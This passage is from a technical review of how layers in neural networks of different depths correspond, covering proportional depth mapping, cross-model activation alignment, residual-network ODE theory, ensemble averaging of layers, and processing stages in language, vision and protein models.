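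This control shows whether the best match is better than chance, but not whether it is in the right place. A uniformly bright heatmap would pass easily, even though small amounts of noise would determine the best match in each column. Wolfram and Schein's scrambled blocks test the location of the matches, as does a fitted curve with its uncertainty.

### Does a more flexible alignment predict better?

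If proportional mapping is right, giving an alignment more freedom should not improve its predictions on new inputs. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*. They took seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 16 to 36 layers, and tried to predict each model's activations from those of every other model, for a total of 42 ordered pairs.

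The MATCHA method predicts each layer of the target model in two steps. It takes a weighted average of all the source model's layers, with weights computed separately for each prompt, and then converts the result to the target's dimensions. It uses the same conversion for every layer. Versions trained for comparison replaced the weighted average with a single source layer. One used the layer at the same relative depth, and another used the layer at the same distance from the output.

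They tested the predictions on 300 new prompts. The scores below show how often the real activations closest to a prediction came from the right prompt. The rule based on distance from the output needs a source model at least as deep as the target, so it has no score in the last row.

| Source model | Number of pairs | Relative depth | Distance from output | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As deep as the target | 6 | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.833 |
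| Deeper | 18 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.847 |
| Shallower | 18 | 0.686 | – | 0.808 |

MATCHA did best in every group, and its advantage over relative depth was largest for models from different families. The learned weights clustered near the proportional line but curved away from it around the middle when the models differed in depth. Sudakov and colleagues suggested that fixed rules may work better for models from the same family, which is another reason not to generalise from the two Qwen models.

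The higher scores are weak evidence against proportional mapping, though. MATCHA gained 0.106 over relative depth when the models were equally deep, compared with 0.090 and 0.122 when they were not. If MATCHA's main advantage were correcting for uneven stretching, the gain should have been clearly smaller for models of equal depth, unless those models also distribute their processing differently across layers. Sudakov and colleagues also trained versions that used the same mixing weights for every prompt. One of these scored 0.71 across the 42 pairs, about the same as relative depth's average of 0.72. MATCHA's advantage therefore seems to come largely from adjusting the mixture to each prompt. Several layers together also hold more information than any single layer.

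The scores may not be very sensitive to the choice of layer. Matching by distance from the output pairs the first layer of a 16-layer model with layer 21 of a 36-layer one, but it did as well as relative depth when the source was deeper. (Relative depth did score higher, 0.918 to 0.874, in a reverse search from real activations to predictions.) One likely reason is that the scores combine all the layers at their original scale. Activations in the residual stream grow with depth, so the late layers affect the scores most, and the two rules pair those layers in nearly the same way.

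A cleaner test would match each target layer to only one source layer. The researcher would find the best monotone alignment on one set of texts, then compare its errors with those of proportional mapping on another set, layer by layer. If the errors were about equal, proportional mapping would be good enough for that pair of networks. Neither Sudakov and colleagues nor Wolfram and Schein made this comparison.

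### Vision models and language models

The pattern also depends on the kind of network. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, studied 25 vision transformers and 19 language models using photographs and their captions. They compared displacements, meaning the vector from one input's activations to another's. After reducing both models to 500 dimensions, equalising the variance in every direction and rotating one model's activations to fit the other's, they calculated

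$$\cos(a_i - a_j,\; b_i - b_j)$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' activations for input $i$. The score is high if going from one photograph to another means moving in the same direction in both models. In overall comparisons, untrained networks scored close to zero.

Shang and colleagues then computed the score for every pair of layers. For two vision models, the heatmap showed a diagonal, meaning that layers at similar relative depths matched best. For two language models, layers were broadly similar across the heatmap, especially in the middle and deep layers. When they compared a language model with a vision model, nearly every language layer matched the deep vision layers. They suggested this was because vision transformers build up gradually from simple visual features to meaning, whereas language models have information about meaning from the token embeddings onwards.

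Layers at the same fraction of depth clearly do not correspond when a language model is compared with a vision model, since a language layer at 0.2 of depth best matches layers near the end of the vision model. The diagonal between vision models is consistent with matching by fraction of depth, but Shang and colleagues described it as layer $\ell$ matching layer $\ell$. If two networks have the same depth, matching by layer index would produce the same diagonal.

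Shang and colleagues' result for language models seems to contradict Wolfram and Schein, who found a diagonal in every pair. The two teams used different measures and texts, and summarised each text differently. Shang and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens in a caption, which probably preserves information about its words at every depth. Wolfram and Schein used only the last token, whose activations change from representing that token to predicting the next one. This change could make layers at different depths easier to tell apart. Running both measures on the same activations would show whether this explains the disagreement. Until then, a diagonal between language models is best treated as a finding about a particular measure and way of summarising the text.

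### Comparisons that assume the answer

Some studies compare models only at equal fractions of depth, so they cannot test whether those layers are the best matches. Wu and Khosla did this for their sixteen language models, correlating the distances between sentences in one model with those in another, and found that agreement declined overall with depth. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) used a similar measure on five models and found a dip instead. Agreement was at least 0.90 at the embeddings, where overlapping vocabulary makes high agreement almost inevitable. It fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle of the network, with its lowest point at 25% of depth, and recovered to about 0.65 at the final layer.

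Such a dip could mean that models differ most in their middle layers, but a poor alignment could also produce it. Proportional mapping always pairs first layers with first and last with last, so any error in it must fall in between. When Wolfram and Schein paired each layer with its best match instead, the middle layers of different models were about as similar as the early and late ones. They used a different measure, so the two results are not directly comparable. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could choose each layer's best match on one set of texts and measure agreement on another. If the dip became much shallower, misalignment would account for much of it.

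## Why might computation stretch with depth, and when would it not?

The right way to pair layers depends on what a network does with extra depth. It might do new work or divide a shallower network's work into smaller steps, the two possibilities that Csordás and colleagues considered. It might also make many similar estimates and average out their errors. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tested all three possibilities on language models in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, to explain why deeper models predict text better.

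### Three accounts of depth

Under the hypothesis called compositional assembly, each layer builds more abstract features from those of the previous layer. A deeper network would learn the same simple features in its early layers and add more abstract ones in its later layers. The right rule would then be to match layers by index, so layer 5 of a 12-layer model would match layer 5 of a 48-layer model, and layers 13 to 48 would have no counterpart.

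Under procedural assembly, the layers take small steps along a smooth path from input to output. A deeper network follows the same path in shorter steps. If the whole path takes one unit of time, layer $l$ of $L$ reaches time $l/L$, so proportional mapping is right.

Under ensemble averaging, each middle layer makes its own noisy estimate of the same overall change, and the network averages the estimates. Swapping two middle layers would therefore make little difference, and layer 6 of the smaller model would match any middle layer of the larger model about equally well.

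This last conclusion applies to what each layer adds, not to the running total in the residual stream. Let $g$ be the overall change, and let each of $L$ layers add $g/L$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon_i/L$. After $l$ layers the stream is

$$h_l = h_0 + \frac{l}{L}\,g + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\varepsilon_i$$

The middle term depends only on relative depth. The error term's typical size is proportional to $\sqrt{l}/L$, which shrinks at any fixed relative depth as the network gets deeper. So even if the layers are interchangeable, the states between them still line up by relative depth. The language model heatmaps in the previous section compared states, so their diagonals could come from either averaging or small smooth steps.

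### Depth as continuous time

The idea that relative depth acts as time comes from a method for solving differential equations. Such an equation gives a velocity for every position and time. Euler's method follows the path approximately by taking $N$ short straight steps, each lasting $1/N$. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, wrote a ResNet in the same form, with $\theta_n$ as the weights of layer $n$:

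$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \frac{1}{N} f(x_n, \theta_n)$$

The state after $n$ steps should then be close to $x(n/N)$, the position on the path at time $n/N$. They proved that the gap is at most

$$\lVert x_n - x(n/N)\rVert \le \frac{e^{\Lambda}-1}{2\Lambda N}\,C_N$$

where $\Lambda$ limits how strongly the velocity depends on position and $C_N$ is the largest acceleration along the path. If $C_N$ stays bounded, the gap shrinks as $1/N$. Two networks with $L$ and $M$ layers that follow the same path will then differ, at equal fractions of depth, by at most a constant times $1/L + 1/M$.

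But $C_N$ can grow as fast as $N$ if neighbouring layers have very different weights. In one of their examples, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each layer adds $\theta^2/N$. Every layer therefore adds $1/N$, taking the network from 0 to 1. A smooth curve drawn through the weights has to pass through zero between layers, where the velocity is also zero, so the differential equation only reaches 1/3. Adding layers never closes this gap. Proportional mapping still works perfectly here, because the network is at 0.5 halfway through, whatever its depth. Smooth weights are therefore sufficient to justify proportional mapping, but not necessary.

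*Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) designs networks whose weights vary smoothly with depth. They learn a weight function $\theta(t)$, and each layer uses the function's value at the corresponding time, so relative depth has a definite meaning. Ordinary training does not guarantee this. In *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*, Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) examined how trained weights change as ResNets get deeper. Depending on the architecture, including the smoothness of the activation function, they found either a different kind of ordinary differential equation, a stochastic differential equation, or neither.

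More recent theory gives a better reason to expect proportional mapping. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, considered networks whose layers start with independent random weights, so that neighbouring layers have nothing in common. After a fixed number of training steps, these networks still approach a single differential equation as they get deeper. With $L$ layers and $M$ hidden units per layer, the error in the output is at most of order

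$$\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{LM}}$$

The first term is the usual error of Euler's method. The second comes from the random weights, and it falls with depth because successive layers average out each other's randomness. Averaging can therefore produce a smooth path, so both accounts can be true.

The theorem assumes that each layer's output scales as $1/L$, and that networks of different depths share their data and training procedure. Two models from different developers may follow different paths, or the same path at different speeds. If only the speeds differ, the right alignment is monotone but not proportional.

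### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. They ran two million tokens of web text through models including Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. The first and last layers turned the residual stream by nearly 90 degrees. Most of the middle layers turned it by similar, much smaller angles, which Liu and colleagues approximated as 0.45 radians, or 26 degrees. About 99.6% of tokens followed this pattern. For the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, the residual stream stopped turning early. If each layer added a new level of abstraction, many more of the easy tokens should have stopped early.

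Liu and colleagues then compared Pythia models of different depths. The first and last layers made similarly large turns in all of them, while the average turn in the middle layers shrank roughly as $1/L$. This counts against matching middle layers by index, since layer 5 makes a smaller update in a deeper model. They also found that the directions of neighbouring updates were only weakly correlated, whereas consecutive steps on a smooth path should point in nearly the same direction.

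Weakly correlated layer updates can still add up to a steady drift. Suppose 22 middle layers make updates of equal length, and any two updates have a cosine similarity of 0.1. The component they share moves the state by $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 32%, of the total length of the updates. The unrelated components mostly cancel and move it by only about 20%. With 46 middle layers, the shared movement would still be 32%, but the unrelated movement would fall to 14%. The states would therefore line up more closely by relative depth as the models got deeper.

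To separate averaging from smooth steps, they trained small residual networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer one. If the deep network used the same weights in every layer, its path was smooth. If its layers had independent weights, the path resembled a random walk. The two cases should lead to different improvements with depth:

- **Averaging:** each layer contributes an independent error of order $1/L$. The $L$ errors add up to $\sqrt{L}\times 1/L = 1/\sqrt{L}$. Near its minimum, the loss (a measure of prediction error) grows with the square of this, so it falls as $1/L$.
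- **Smooth steps:** each layer's error is of order $1/L^2$. Independent errors add up to $1/L^{3/2}$, so the loss falls as $1/L^3$.

The experiments gave exponents near 1 for the random walk and near 3 for the smooth path after enough training. For real language models, Liu and colleagues fitted 203 results from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind had trained at many sizes, with the formula

$$\text{loss} = \frac{c_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + \frac{c_L}{L^{\alpha_L}} + \frac{c_D}{D^{\alpha_D}} + \text{loss}_0$$

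where $m$ is the model's width and $D$ is the amount of training data. The depth exponent $\alpha_L$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, close to 1 and far below 3. They concluded that language models probably use most of their layers for ensemble averaging.

The evidence for averaging rather than smooth steps is weaker than it appears from these numbers. The networks that imitated a smooth path also gave exponents near 1 if their training was incomplete. This happened when their targets were sharply peaked, with one output much more likely than the rest, and the next word in a text is often that predictable. Even after training, the angles between neighbouring updates in these networks were far from zero, so large angles in Pythia do not rule out a smooth path. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rigorously exclude other mechanisms. They also measured how far each layer moves the state, not what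 it computes, and did not directly compare the states of different models.

### Are the middle layers interchangeable?

A simplified transformer shows how averaging could arise. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention*, gave it a set of examples with numerical labels and a new input. It had to find the two examples most similar to the input and return the average of their labels. Every layer read the same unchanged examples, so the output was the average of $L$ separate predictions, and reordering the layers would have made no difference. The expected squared error of such an average is exactly

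$$C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}$$

Here $A_L$ is the average squared error of one layer's prediction, and $C_L$ is the average product of two different layers' errors. Adding layers reduces the errors specific to each layer but not the errors that layers share. In the experiments, $A_L$ and $C_L$ both levelled off with depth, so the reducible part of the loss fell as $1/L$.

The design made the layers interchangeable from the start, although Peng and colleagues saw similar scaling after relaxing some of its restrictions. The benefit of depth also depended on the task. One layer was enough when the model only had to copy the label of the single closest example. With linear attention, which cannot focus on a few relevant examples, the same task did benefit from more layers. The first few layers captured the strongest patterns in the data, and weaker patterns needed many more layers.

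Layers in real language models depend on each other much more. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how one layer changes what the next one does. If layer $i$ adds $g_i(h)$ to a state $h$, its effect on layer $j$'s output is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h)$$

This quantity is zero if layer $j$ makes its estimate independently of layer $i$. Kim and Lim divided the quantity's size by the size of layer $j$'s actual output and averaged the ratio over neighbouring pairs of layers. In Pythia-410M, training raised the ratio from 0.35 to 0.62. They also isolated the joint effect of up to six consecutive layers by subtracting what smaller groups could explain. For groups of six, the ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.98.

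These joint effects matter for a model's predictions. Removing one three-layer effect from Pythia-6.9B multiplied its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) by 809, while a random change of the same size only doubled it. The difference was much smaller in Amber-7B, where the two changes multiplied perplexity by 1.8 and 1.05.

Kim and Lim's results are also hard to reconcile with small steps along a smooth path. If each layer's output shrinks as $1/L$, its relative effect on the next layer should shrink at the same rate, so doubling the depth should halve the ratio. The ratio for neighbouring pairs fell by only about 20%, from 0.69 in the 16-layer Pythia model to about 0.55 in the two 32-layer ones, although the models also differ in width and the averages include layers near the ends. The middle layers therefore seem to be neither independent estimates nor simple subdivisions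 of a smooth path.

Another sign of composition would be that harder inputs need more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* with short stories about families. A model had to combine two to ten stated relationships to work out how two people were related. The researchers applied the model's final output step to the states at intermediate layers to see where the answer appeared. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In several of the largest (up to 14 billion parameters), it began to rise a few layers earlier for easy stories. The best match between the layers of a small and a large model could therefore depend on how hard the text is.

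The architecture also affects how a network uses depth. *DepthBench* (2026) compares transformers with different residual connections at roughly equal parameter counts and training budgets. The usual design gained little from being deeper and narrower, and sometimes did worse. Two alternatives, HC and Full AttnRes, improved consistently with the same change. Their layers did more varied work, and the order of the layers mattered more. An alignment rule that works for standard transformers may therefore fail for these designs.

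### Fixing the ends and rescaling the middle

Because the first and last layers in Pythia behave similarly at every depth while the middle layers make smaller updates in deeper models, a mixed rule is a natural choice. It matches the first $a$ layers by index and the last $b$ layers by their distance from the output. In between, it rescales the position:

$$t = \frac{l-a}{L-a-b}, \qquad m = a + (M-a-b)\,t$$

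where $m$ is the matching layer in a network with $M$ layers. Take layer 3 of a 12-layer network and look for its match in a 48-layer one, with one fixed layer at each end. Then $t = (3-1)/(12-2) = 0.2$, and the match is $1 + 46 \times 0.2 = 10.2$. Plain relative depth gives layer 12.

| Layer in the 12-layer network | Relative depth | $a=1$, $b=1$ | $a=1$, $b=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
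| 3 | 12 | 10.2 | 12 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 28.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 37.8 | 45 |
| 11 | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| 12 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

The gap between the mixed rule and relative depth runs from $-a(M/L-1)$ layers at the start of the middle section to $+b(M/L-1)$ at its end. For the 28- and 48-layer Qwen models in the linear-map experiment, with one fixed layer at each end, the gap is at most 0.71 layers, so the diagonal on that experiment's heatmap supports both rules about equally well. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant while both networks get deeper, the gap becomes negligible as a fraction of depth.

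Liu and colleagues offer weak, indirect evidence for fixing the ends. When they replaced $L$ with $L-2$ in their formula for the loss, the exponent changed from 1.2 ± 0.3 to 1.1 ± 0.2. This is slightly closer to the value of 1 that averaging predicts, but the two estimates overlap heavily.

One layer at each end may also be too few. In the OPT family of language models, the last layer did not turn the state by a large angle, and Liu and colleagues suggested that the last few layers together perform a fixed operation. This would make $b$ larger, which would also change the matches for middle layers. In the table, changing $b$ from 1 to 3 moves the match for layer 6 from 24 to 28.5. At the input end, Wolfram and Schein found that the first 15 to 20 layers of large and small models match almost one to one, which would require a much larger $a$.

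Some networks have fixed ends by design. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, trained transformers with an opening section of $P$ layers, a core of $C$ layers that runs $K$ times, and a closing section of $D$ layers. The total depth is

$$P + KC + D$$

With $P=2$, $C=4$ and $D=2$, running the core once gives 8 layers and running it three times gives 16. Relative depth would match layer 2 of the shorter network, the end of its opening section, with layer 4 of the longer one, which is in the core. Setting $a=P$ and $b=D$ avoids this. But when Chen and colleagues built larger models, they enlarged all three sections equally. In that case, plain relative depth keeps the sections aligned, and fixing the ends would misalign them.

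### Spreading a fixed procedure over more layers

Liu and colleagues allowed for the possibility of a weaker form of composition, in which groups of layers do different jobs and a deeper model has larger groups. They tested this with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which a model should complete with "Seattle". They corrupted the name of the landmark, then restored the original state at one layer and one token at a time to see where this recovered the answer. In the 36-layer Pythia-12B, it did so at the landmark's tokens in an earlier group of layers and at "downtown" in a later group. Comparing this with published results for three other models, they judged that each group's size grew roughly in proportion to depth. The evidence is thin because it covers only four models. Five smaller Pythia models gave "Seattle" too little probability to be useful.

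Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the steps of the computation are known in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They generated sentences from artificial grammars shaped like trees. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on for $L$ levels until the tree ends in tokens. In this part, $L$ is the depth of the grammar, not of the network. A grammar with $L=4$ produces sentences of 16 tokens. They created pairs of languages with the same upper rules but different lower ones, so a sentence and its translation share their abstract structure but not their words.

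The best way to predict the next token in such a sentence is a procedure called belief propagation, which works up the tree and then back down. For $L=4$, it has seven steps:

1. Three upward steps use the tokens so far to estimate the hidden symbols above the current token, first for its group of two tokens, then four, then eight.
2. Four downward steps use these estimates to predict the symbols above the next token, from the group of eight down to the pair, and finally the token itself.

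In general there are $L-1$ upward steps and $L$ downward ones, or $2L-1$ in total, and each step needs the results of earlier ones.

Doshi and colleagues trained 8-layer transformers on these languages and compared the states for each sentence and its translation. Their measure finds a sentence's nearest neighbour in one language and checks how close the same neighbour is in the other. Similarity was low near the input, highest in the middle and low again near the output. The theory predicts this pattern because the middle steps work on symbols the languages share. Linear maps could also predict the results of the theory's steps from the layers expected to hold them.

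They then trained transformers of different depths on the same data. The similarity curve kept its general shape and stretched over the available layers, as long as the network had enough layers for the procedure. If the stretching is even, step $k$ finishes near layer $kn/(2L-1)$ of an $n$-layer network, the same relative depth in every network. With $L=4$, the third step would finish near layer 3.4 of an 8-layer network or layer 10.3 of a 24-layer one. The theory specifies the steps but not why training would spread them evenly, and similar curves are only a rough test of evenness.

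This example weakens the link between composition and matching by index. The steps build on each other, but their number depends on the grammar, so a deeper network has no further steps to add. It can only spread the same steps over more layers, which could also produce the smaller middle updates that Liu and colleagues found. Matching by index is right if the extra layers carry out extra steps.

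Stretching can also fail when one of the networks is too shallow to finish the procedure. *When Does Depth Help?* reports that in small three- and four-layer transformers for tabular data, the effective number of dimensions in the activations doubled and did not fall again, while in a five-layer model it doubled and then returned to its starting value. Matching by relative depth would pair the last layer of the three-layer model, where the representation is still expanded, with the last layer of the five-layer model, where it has contracted.

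### When equally deep networks use different algorithms

Two networks can also solve the same task in different ways. For grammars whose trees always have the same shape, a shortcut takes $L+1$ steps instead of $2L-1$. The upward steps are the same, but a single final update replaces the downward sequence. The shared symbols then remain prominent until just before the output, so the similarity between translations should peak in the penultimate layer instead of the middle.

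Doshi and colleagues found both patterns in transformers with 8 layers. Which one appeared depended on the number of training sentences and the rate of code-switching (how often part of a sentence was replaced with its equivalent in the other language). With about a million sentences and no code-switching, the models showed the shortcut's pattern. As code-switching increased, the peak moved to the middle. A likely reason is that a model processing mixed sentences has to identify which language's rules apply to each part, which favours the full downward sequence.

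These networks are equally deep, so matching by index, by relative depth or with fixed ends would always pair layer 4 of one with layer 4 of the other, even when similarity peaks near layer 4 in one and at layer 7 in the other. No rule based only on the number of layers can correct this.

The shortcut may be less relevant to natural language because it relies on knowing the shape of the tree in advance. When Doshi and colleagues let each symbol expand into either two or three others, so that the models had to infer the shape, similarity peaked at intermediate layers. It also peaked at intermediate layers in OLMo-3-7B, a pretrained language model they tested on English sentences and their Polish translations.

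## What does a zero-to-one scale hide about stages?

Networks can go through the same stages in the same order but use different shares of their layers for each one. A layer's relative depth shows how much of the network comes before it, but not which stage it belongs to.

### Stages fixed by the designer

ResNets are the clearest example because their designers chose where each stage begins and ends. ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152 all have four stages, made of blocks with three convolutions each. ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, and ResNet-101 has 3, 4, 23 and 3, so all of ResNet-101's extra depth is in the third stage. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) lists the last layers of ResNet-152's four stages as 10, 34, 142 and 151. One convolution comes before the first stage, so the stages have 3, 8, 36 and 3 blocks.

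Dividing the running total of blocks by the number of blocks in the network gives the position where each stage ends:

| Network | Blocks per stage | End of stage 1 | End of stage 2 | End of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| ResNet-101 | 3, 4, 23, 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-152 | 3, 8, 36, 3 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.94 |

Counting individual layers instead of blocks moves these boundaries by little more than one percentage point.

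Position 0.3 pairs block 5 of ResNet-50 with block 10 of ResNet-101. Block 5 is in the second stage, where the image grid has 28 × 28 cells and 512 channels. Block 10 is in the third stage, where the grid has 14 × 14 cells and 1,024 channels. Each cell of the coarser grid corresponds to four times as much of the photograph, and block 10's output has half as many numbers as block 5's (200,704 instead of 401,408).

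The two networks are in different stages wherever one has passed a boundary that the other has yet to reach. Adding up the gaps between corresponding boundaries gives the total:

$$(0.188-0.091)+(0.438-0.212)+(0.909-0.813) \approx 0.42$$

Relative depth therefore pairs layers from different stages over 42% of the scale. The sum works because these networks are never more than one stage apart. The figure is 47% for ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, but only 7% for ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, even though ResNet-152 has about 50% more blocks than ResNet-101. The mismatch depends on how the designers distributed the extra blocks across the stages rather than on how many they added.

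Layers in different stages could still represent photographs in similar ways, so a mismatch between stages does not prove a mismatch in content. The intrinsic dimension curves offer some evidence that the stages matter. Huang and colleagues found that the dimension peaked at the end of the second stage in both networks they measured, at 47% of depth in ResNet-18 and 43% in ResNet-34. Doimo ran 90,000 ImageNet photographs through ResNet-152 and also found the peak at the end of the second stage, but at only 22% of depth. The peak therefore seems to move a long way towards the input on a relative-depth plot, even though it stays at the end of the same stage.

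This agreement is partly due to widely spaced measurements, as it was for the networks that Huang and colleagues studied. Doimo measured ResNet-152 mainly at the ends of its stages, and the measurements on either side of the peak were at 7% and 93% of depth.

Doimo also examined how the photographs cluster in ResNet-152. They formed a single cluster at layer 34 and two by layer 97, one for animals and one for objects. Clusters for individual classes appeared only around layer 140, just before the end of the third stage. In a vision transformer, which repeats one block design throughout, clusters formed more gradually and were already present in the middle. At a depth of 0.5, the transformer therefore has clusters, while ResNet-152 has yet to separate animals from objects.

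### Stages formed in training

A standard language model also repeats one layer design throughout, so any stages in it must form during training. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, looked for such stages in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They deleted each layer in turn, so that the residual stream skipped it, or swapped it with its neighbour, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing or moving the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Either change to the middle layers had little effect on the predictions.

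Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and earlier research to propose four stages:

| Stage | What the layers do | Signs of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Deleting or swapping layers does severe damage; attention favours the previous five tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about meaning | Probes improve, but the model makes little progress towards its next-token prediction |
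| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate next tokens | MLPs contribute more; neurons that make particular tokens more likely appear |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that would blur the prediction | Neurons that make tokens less likely outnumber those that make them more likely |

They tracked progress towards the prediction with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate states. They placed the start of prediction ensembling about halfway through the model, but described the boundaries as fuzzy. Stages can overlap, and different kinds of token can go through them differently. A later version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), keeps the four stages and again finds the early and final layers the most sensitive.

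No single measurement identifies all four stages. For example, deleting layers distinguishes the fragile layers at either end from the robust ones in the middle, but shows little about where feature engineering ends and prediction ensembling begins.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) proposed three stages with a sharper first boundary in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. Language models commonly place a marker token at the start of a text. Somewhere in the early layers, the marker's activations typically grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Many attention heads then put much of their attention on the marker, which contributes almost nothing to the other tokens, so less information moves between tokens.

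The third sign of this boundary is a fall in entropy. Take the table of activations for one text, with a row for each token, and let $\sigma_j$ be its singular values, which measure how strongly the table extends in each of its independent directions. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

It is low when a few directions dominate. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that one very large token forces it down. If $M$ is the squared length of the marker's activations and $R$ is the total squared length of all the others, the share of the strongest direction is at least

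$$p_1 \ge \frac{M}{M+R}$$

Suppose the marker has length 1,000 and 500 other tokens have length 1. Then $M$ is 1,000,000 and $R$ is 500, so one direction accounts for at least 99.95% of the total. The researchers confirmed the connection by removing the first MLP's contribution to the marker in Llama-3-8B. The entropy then stayed near 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention heads no longer focused on the marker.

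Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call the middle stage "compression", but the fall in entropy is weak evidence that a model compresses the meaning of a text. In the example, the entropy could collapse while the 500 ordinary tokens kept all their variety. The researchers also found that probes did best between 25 and 75% of depth. This fits their suggestion that compression makes information easier to read, but the overlap alone doesn't show that compression caused the better results.

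They placed the three stages at these positions:

- Mixing, from 0 to 20% of depth, in which attention spreads widely and tokens exchange information.
- Compression, from 20 to 85%, in which the marker dominates.
- Refinement, from 85 to 100%, in which the other tokens' activations grow until they are closer in size to the marker's, and attention narrows to patterns such as looking at the previous token.

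The two accounts place some boundaries differently because they rely on different tests. A layer at 0.6 of depth is in the prediction ensembling stage under the four-stage account and in the compression stage under the three-stage one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also saw the models' answers start to improve at around 40 to 60% of depth, but they did not count this as a new stage because the marker's large activations neither appear nor disappear there. The boundary at 85% is less sharp than it looks, since the other tokens' activations start growing at 40 to 60%.

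### Do the boundaries stay at the same fraction?

The first boundary falls at considerably different depths in different models. In Llama-3-8B, the marker's activations surge in the first of 32 layers, at 0.03 of depth. In Qwen2-7B, they surge in the fourth and fifth of 28 layers, at 0.14 to 0.18. In Pythia-410M, the main transition is at layer 5 of 24, a little over 0.2, whatever the input. At 0.1 of depth, then, Llama-3-8B is already in the compression stage, while the other two are still in the mixing stage.

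These three models come from different families, so comparing them cannot show what happens to the boundary as a model grows. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found the three signs in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, which they tested on a single maths problem. Even if larger models have the same stages, the boundaries may not stay at the same fraction of depth. To check this, researchers would need to report each boundary's position in several models of different sizes from one family.

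Protein models provide better evidence that a stage takes up a constant fraction of a network's depth. Valeriani and colleagues compared three ESM-2 models with 12, 33 and 36 blocks. In all three, the early peak in intrinsic dimension took up roughly the first third of the network, which is about four blocks in the smallest model and twelve in the largest. Block 8 is therefore past the peak in the smallest model but inside it in the largest, so matching by index would pair different stages. They also found that only about half of each protein's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one block to the next in the first 40% of the network, compared with more than 90% on the plateau of the larger models. The boundary is approximate, but it clearly moves to later blocks in deeper models.

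Other stages may take a fixed number of layers. Lad and colleagues regarded the first layer as an extension of the embedding and, in their abstract, placed residual sharpening in the last layer. One layer is 8% of the 12-layer GPT-2 small but only 2% of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. If these stages always take one layer, their boundaries move towards 0 and 1 as models get deeper, which fits the previous section's case for fixing the ends.

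A stage can also be missing. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) compares standard transformers with ones that use gated attention, which learns to turn parts of the attention output up or down depending on the input. The standard model went through the three stages. In the gated model, the filtering seemed to be spread over all the layers, which may reduce or remove the need for a separate compression stage. If so, a layer in the middle of the standard model has no exact counterpart in the gated one, however depth is rescaled.

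A stage sometimes occurs without its usual landmark. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that all the tokens in Gemma-7B had large activations from the start, and that the model shrank the ordinary tokens' activations instead of enlarging the marker's. A researcher who looked only for a surge in the marker's activations would miss the boundary, even though the relative sizes of the tokens' activations changed much as they did in the other models.

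### When a curve gains a peak

If a larger network only stretched a smaller one's computation over more layers, their curves would have the same number of peaks, because stretching an axis, even unevenly, moves peaks without adding any.

Valeriani and colleagues found that the shape of the intrinsic dimension curve changes with model size in Image GPT, a family of transformers that generate images pixel by pixel. In the smallest model, with 24 blocks, intrinsic dimension rose to a single peak. The models with 36 and 48 blocks had an early peak, a dip and then a second, shallower peak near the output. No monotone alignment of layers, including proportional mapping, can match the smallest model's curve to the other two.

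The layers with the most information about a photograph's category were still at a relative depth of about 0.4 in all three models. Relative depth is therefore a good guide to where these layers are, but not to what happens after them. Valeriani and colleagues compared the largest model to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, so the second peak may come from turning an abstract description back into pixels.

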